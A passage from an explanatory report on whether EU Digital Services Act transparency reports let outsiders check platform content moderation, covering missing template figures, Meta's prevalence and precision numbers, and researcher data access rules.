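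Platforms also complied unevenly with the language requirement in their reports for the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

The template covers some of what a volume check needs.

| Figure | In the EU template? |
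|---|---|
| Number of moderation actions | Yes, by type of violation and restriction |
| Number of items examined | No |
| Prevalence of violations | No |
| Precision and recall | Yes, for automated systems |
| Appeals and reversals | Yes |

Without the number of items examined, an outsider can't calculate a flag rate. The check also works with counts, so an outsider could instead compare the number of flags with an independent estimate of the number of violations, but making that estimate usually requires knowing how many items users posted. The reports therefore don't give enough information to run the check. A second round of reports appeared in August 2026 (Social Media Today, 2026) and uses the same template.

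Meta voluntarily publishes more than the template requires, including prevalence for several kinds of violation. According to Meta, adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. This figure cannbe compared with the number of posts removed, because the company measures how often people see violating content, not how much of it exists (Facebook, 2019). Like Pinterest's estimates, it leaves out posts that the system removed before anyone saw them. Meta also produces the estimate itself, and it announced in March 2026 that it would begin using AI tools in these measurements. An auditor would need to know whether these tools share errors with the AI systems that remove posts.

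Meta's published precision of about 91% makes the volume check less necessary if outsiders trust that figure. They cannot repeat the sampling, and the figure covers most enforcement actions but not all. Facebook's EU report gave a precision of 96% for automated moderation in the second half of 2025, while Meta reported only "more than 90%" worldwide for the third quarter. Both can be right because they cover different regions and different mixes of human and automated decisions.

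Other documents may fill some of the gaps. The largest platforms must publish yearly risk assessments and independent audits, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library where people can search them with an AI assistant. Davy finds that such reports rarely contain the metrics needed to judge whether moderation works, but he considers the reports a realistic place to demand those metrics. He also points to the Digital Services Act's data access rules, which let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms. A researcher could request the number of items a classifier examined and a random sample of the ones it flagged.

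These duties apply to online intermediaries such as social networks and marketplaces. They do not cover a hospital's sepsis alerts or a university's use of an AI-text detector, so an auditor of those systems has to rely on voluntary disclosure, other laws or independent research.
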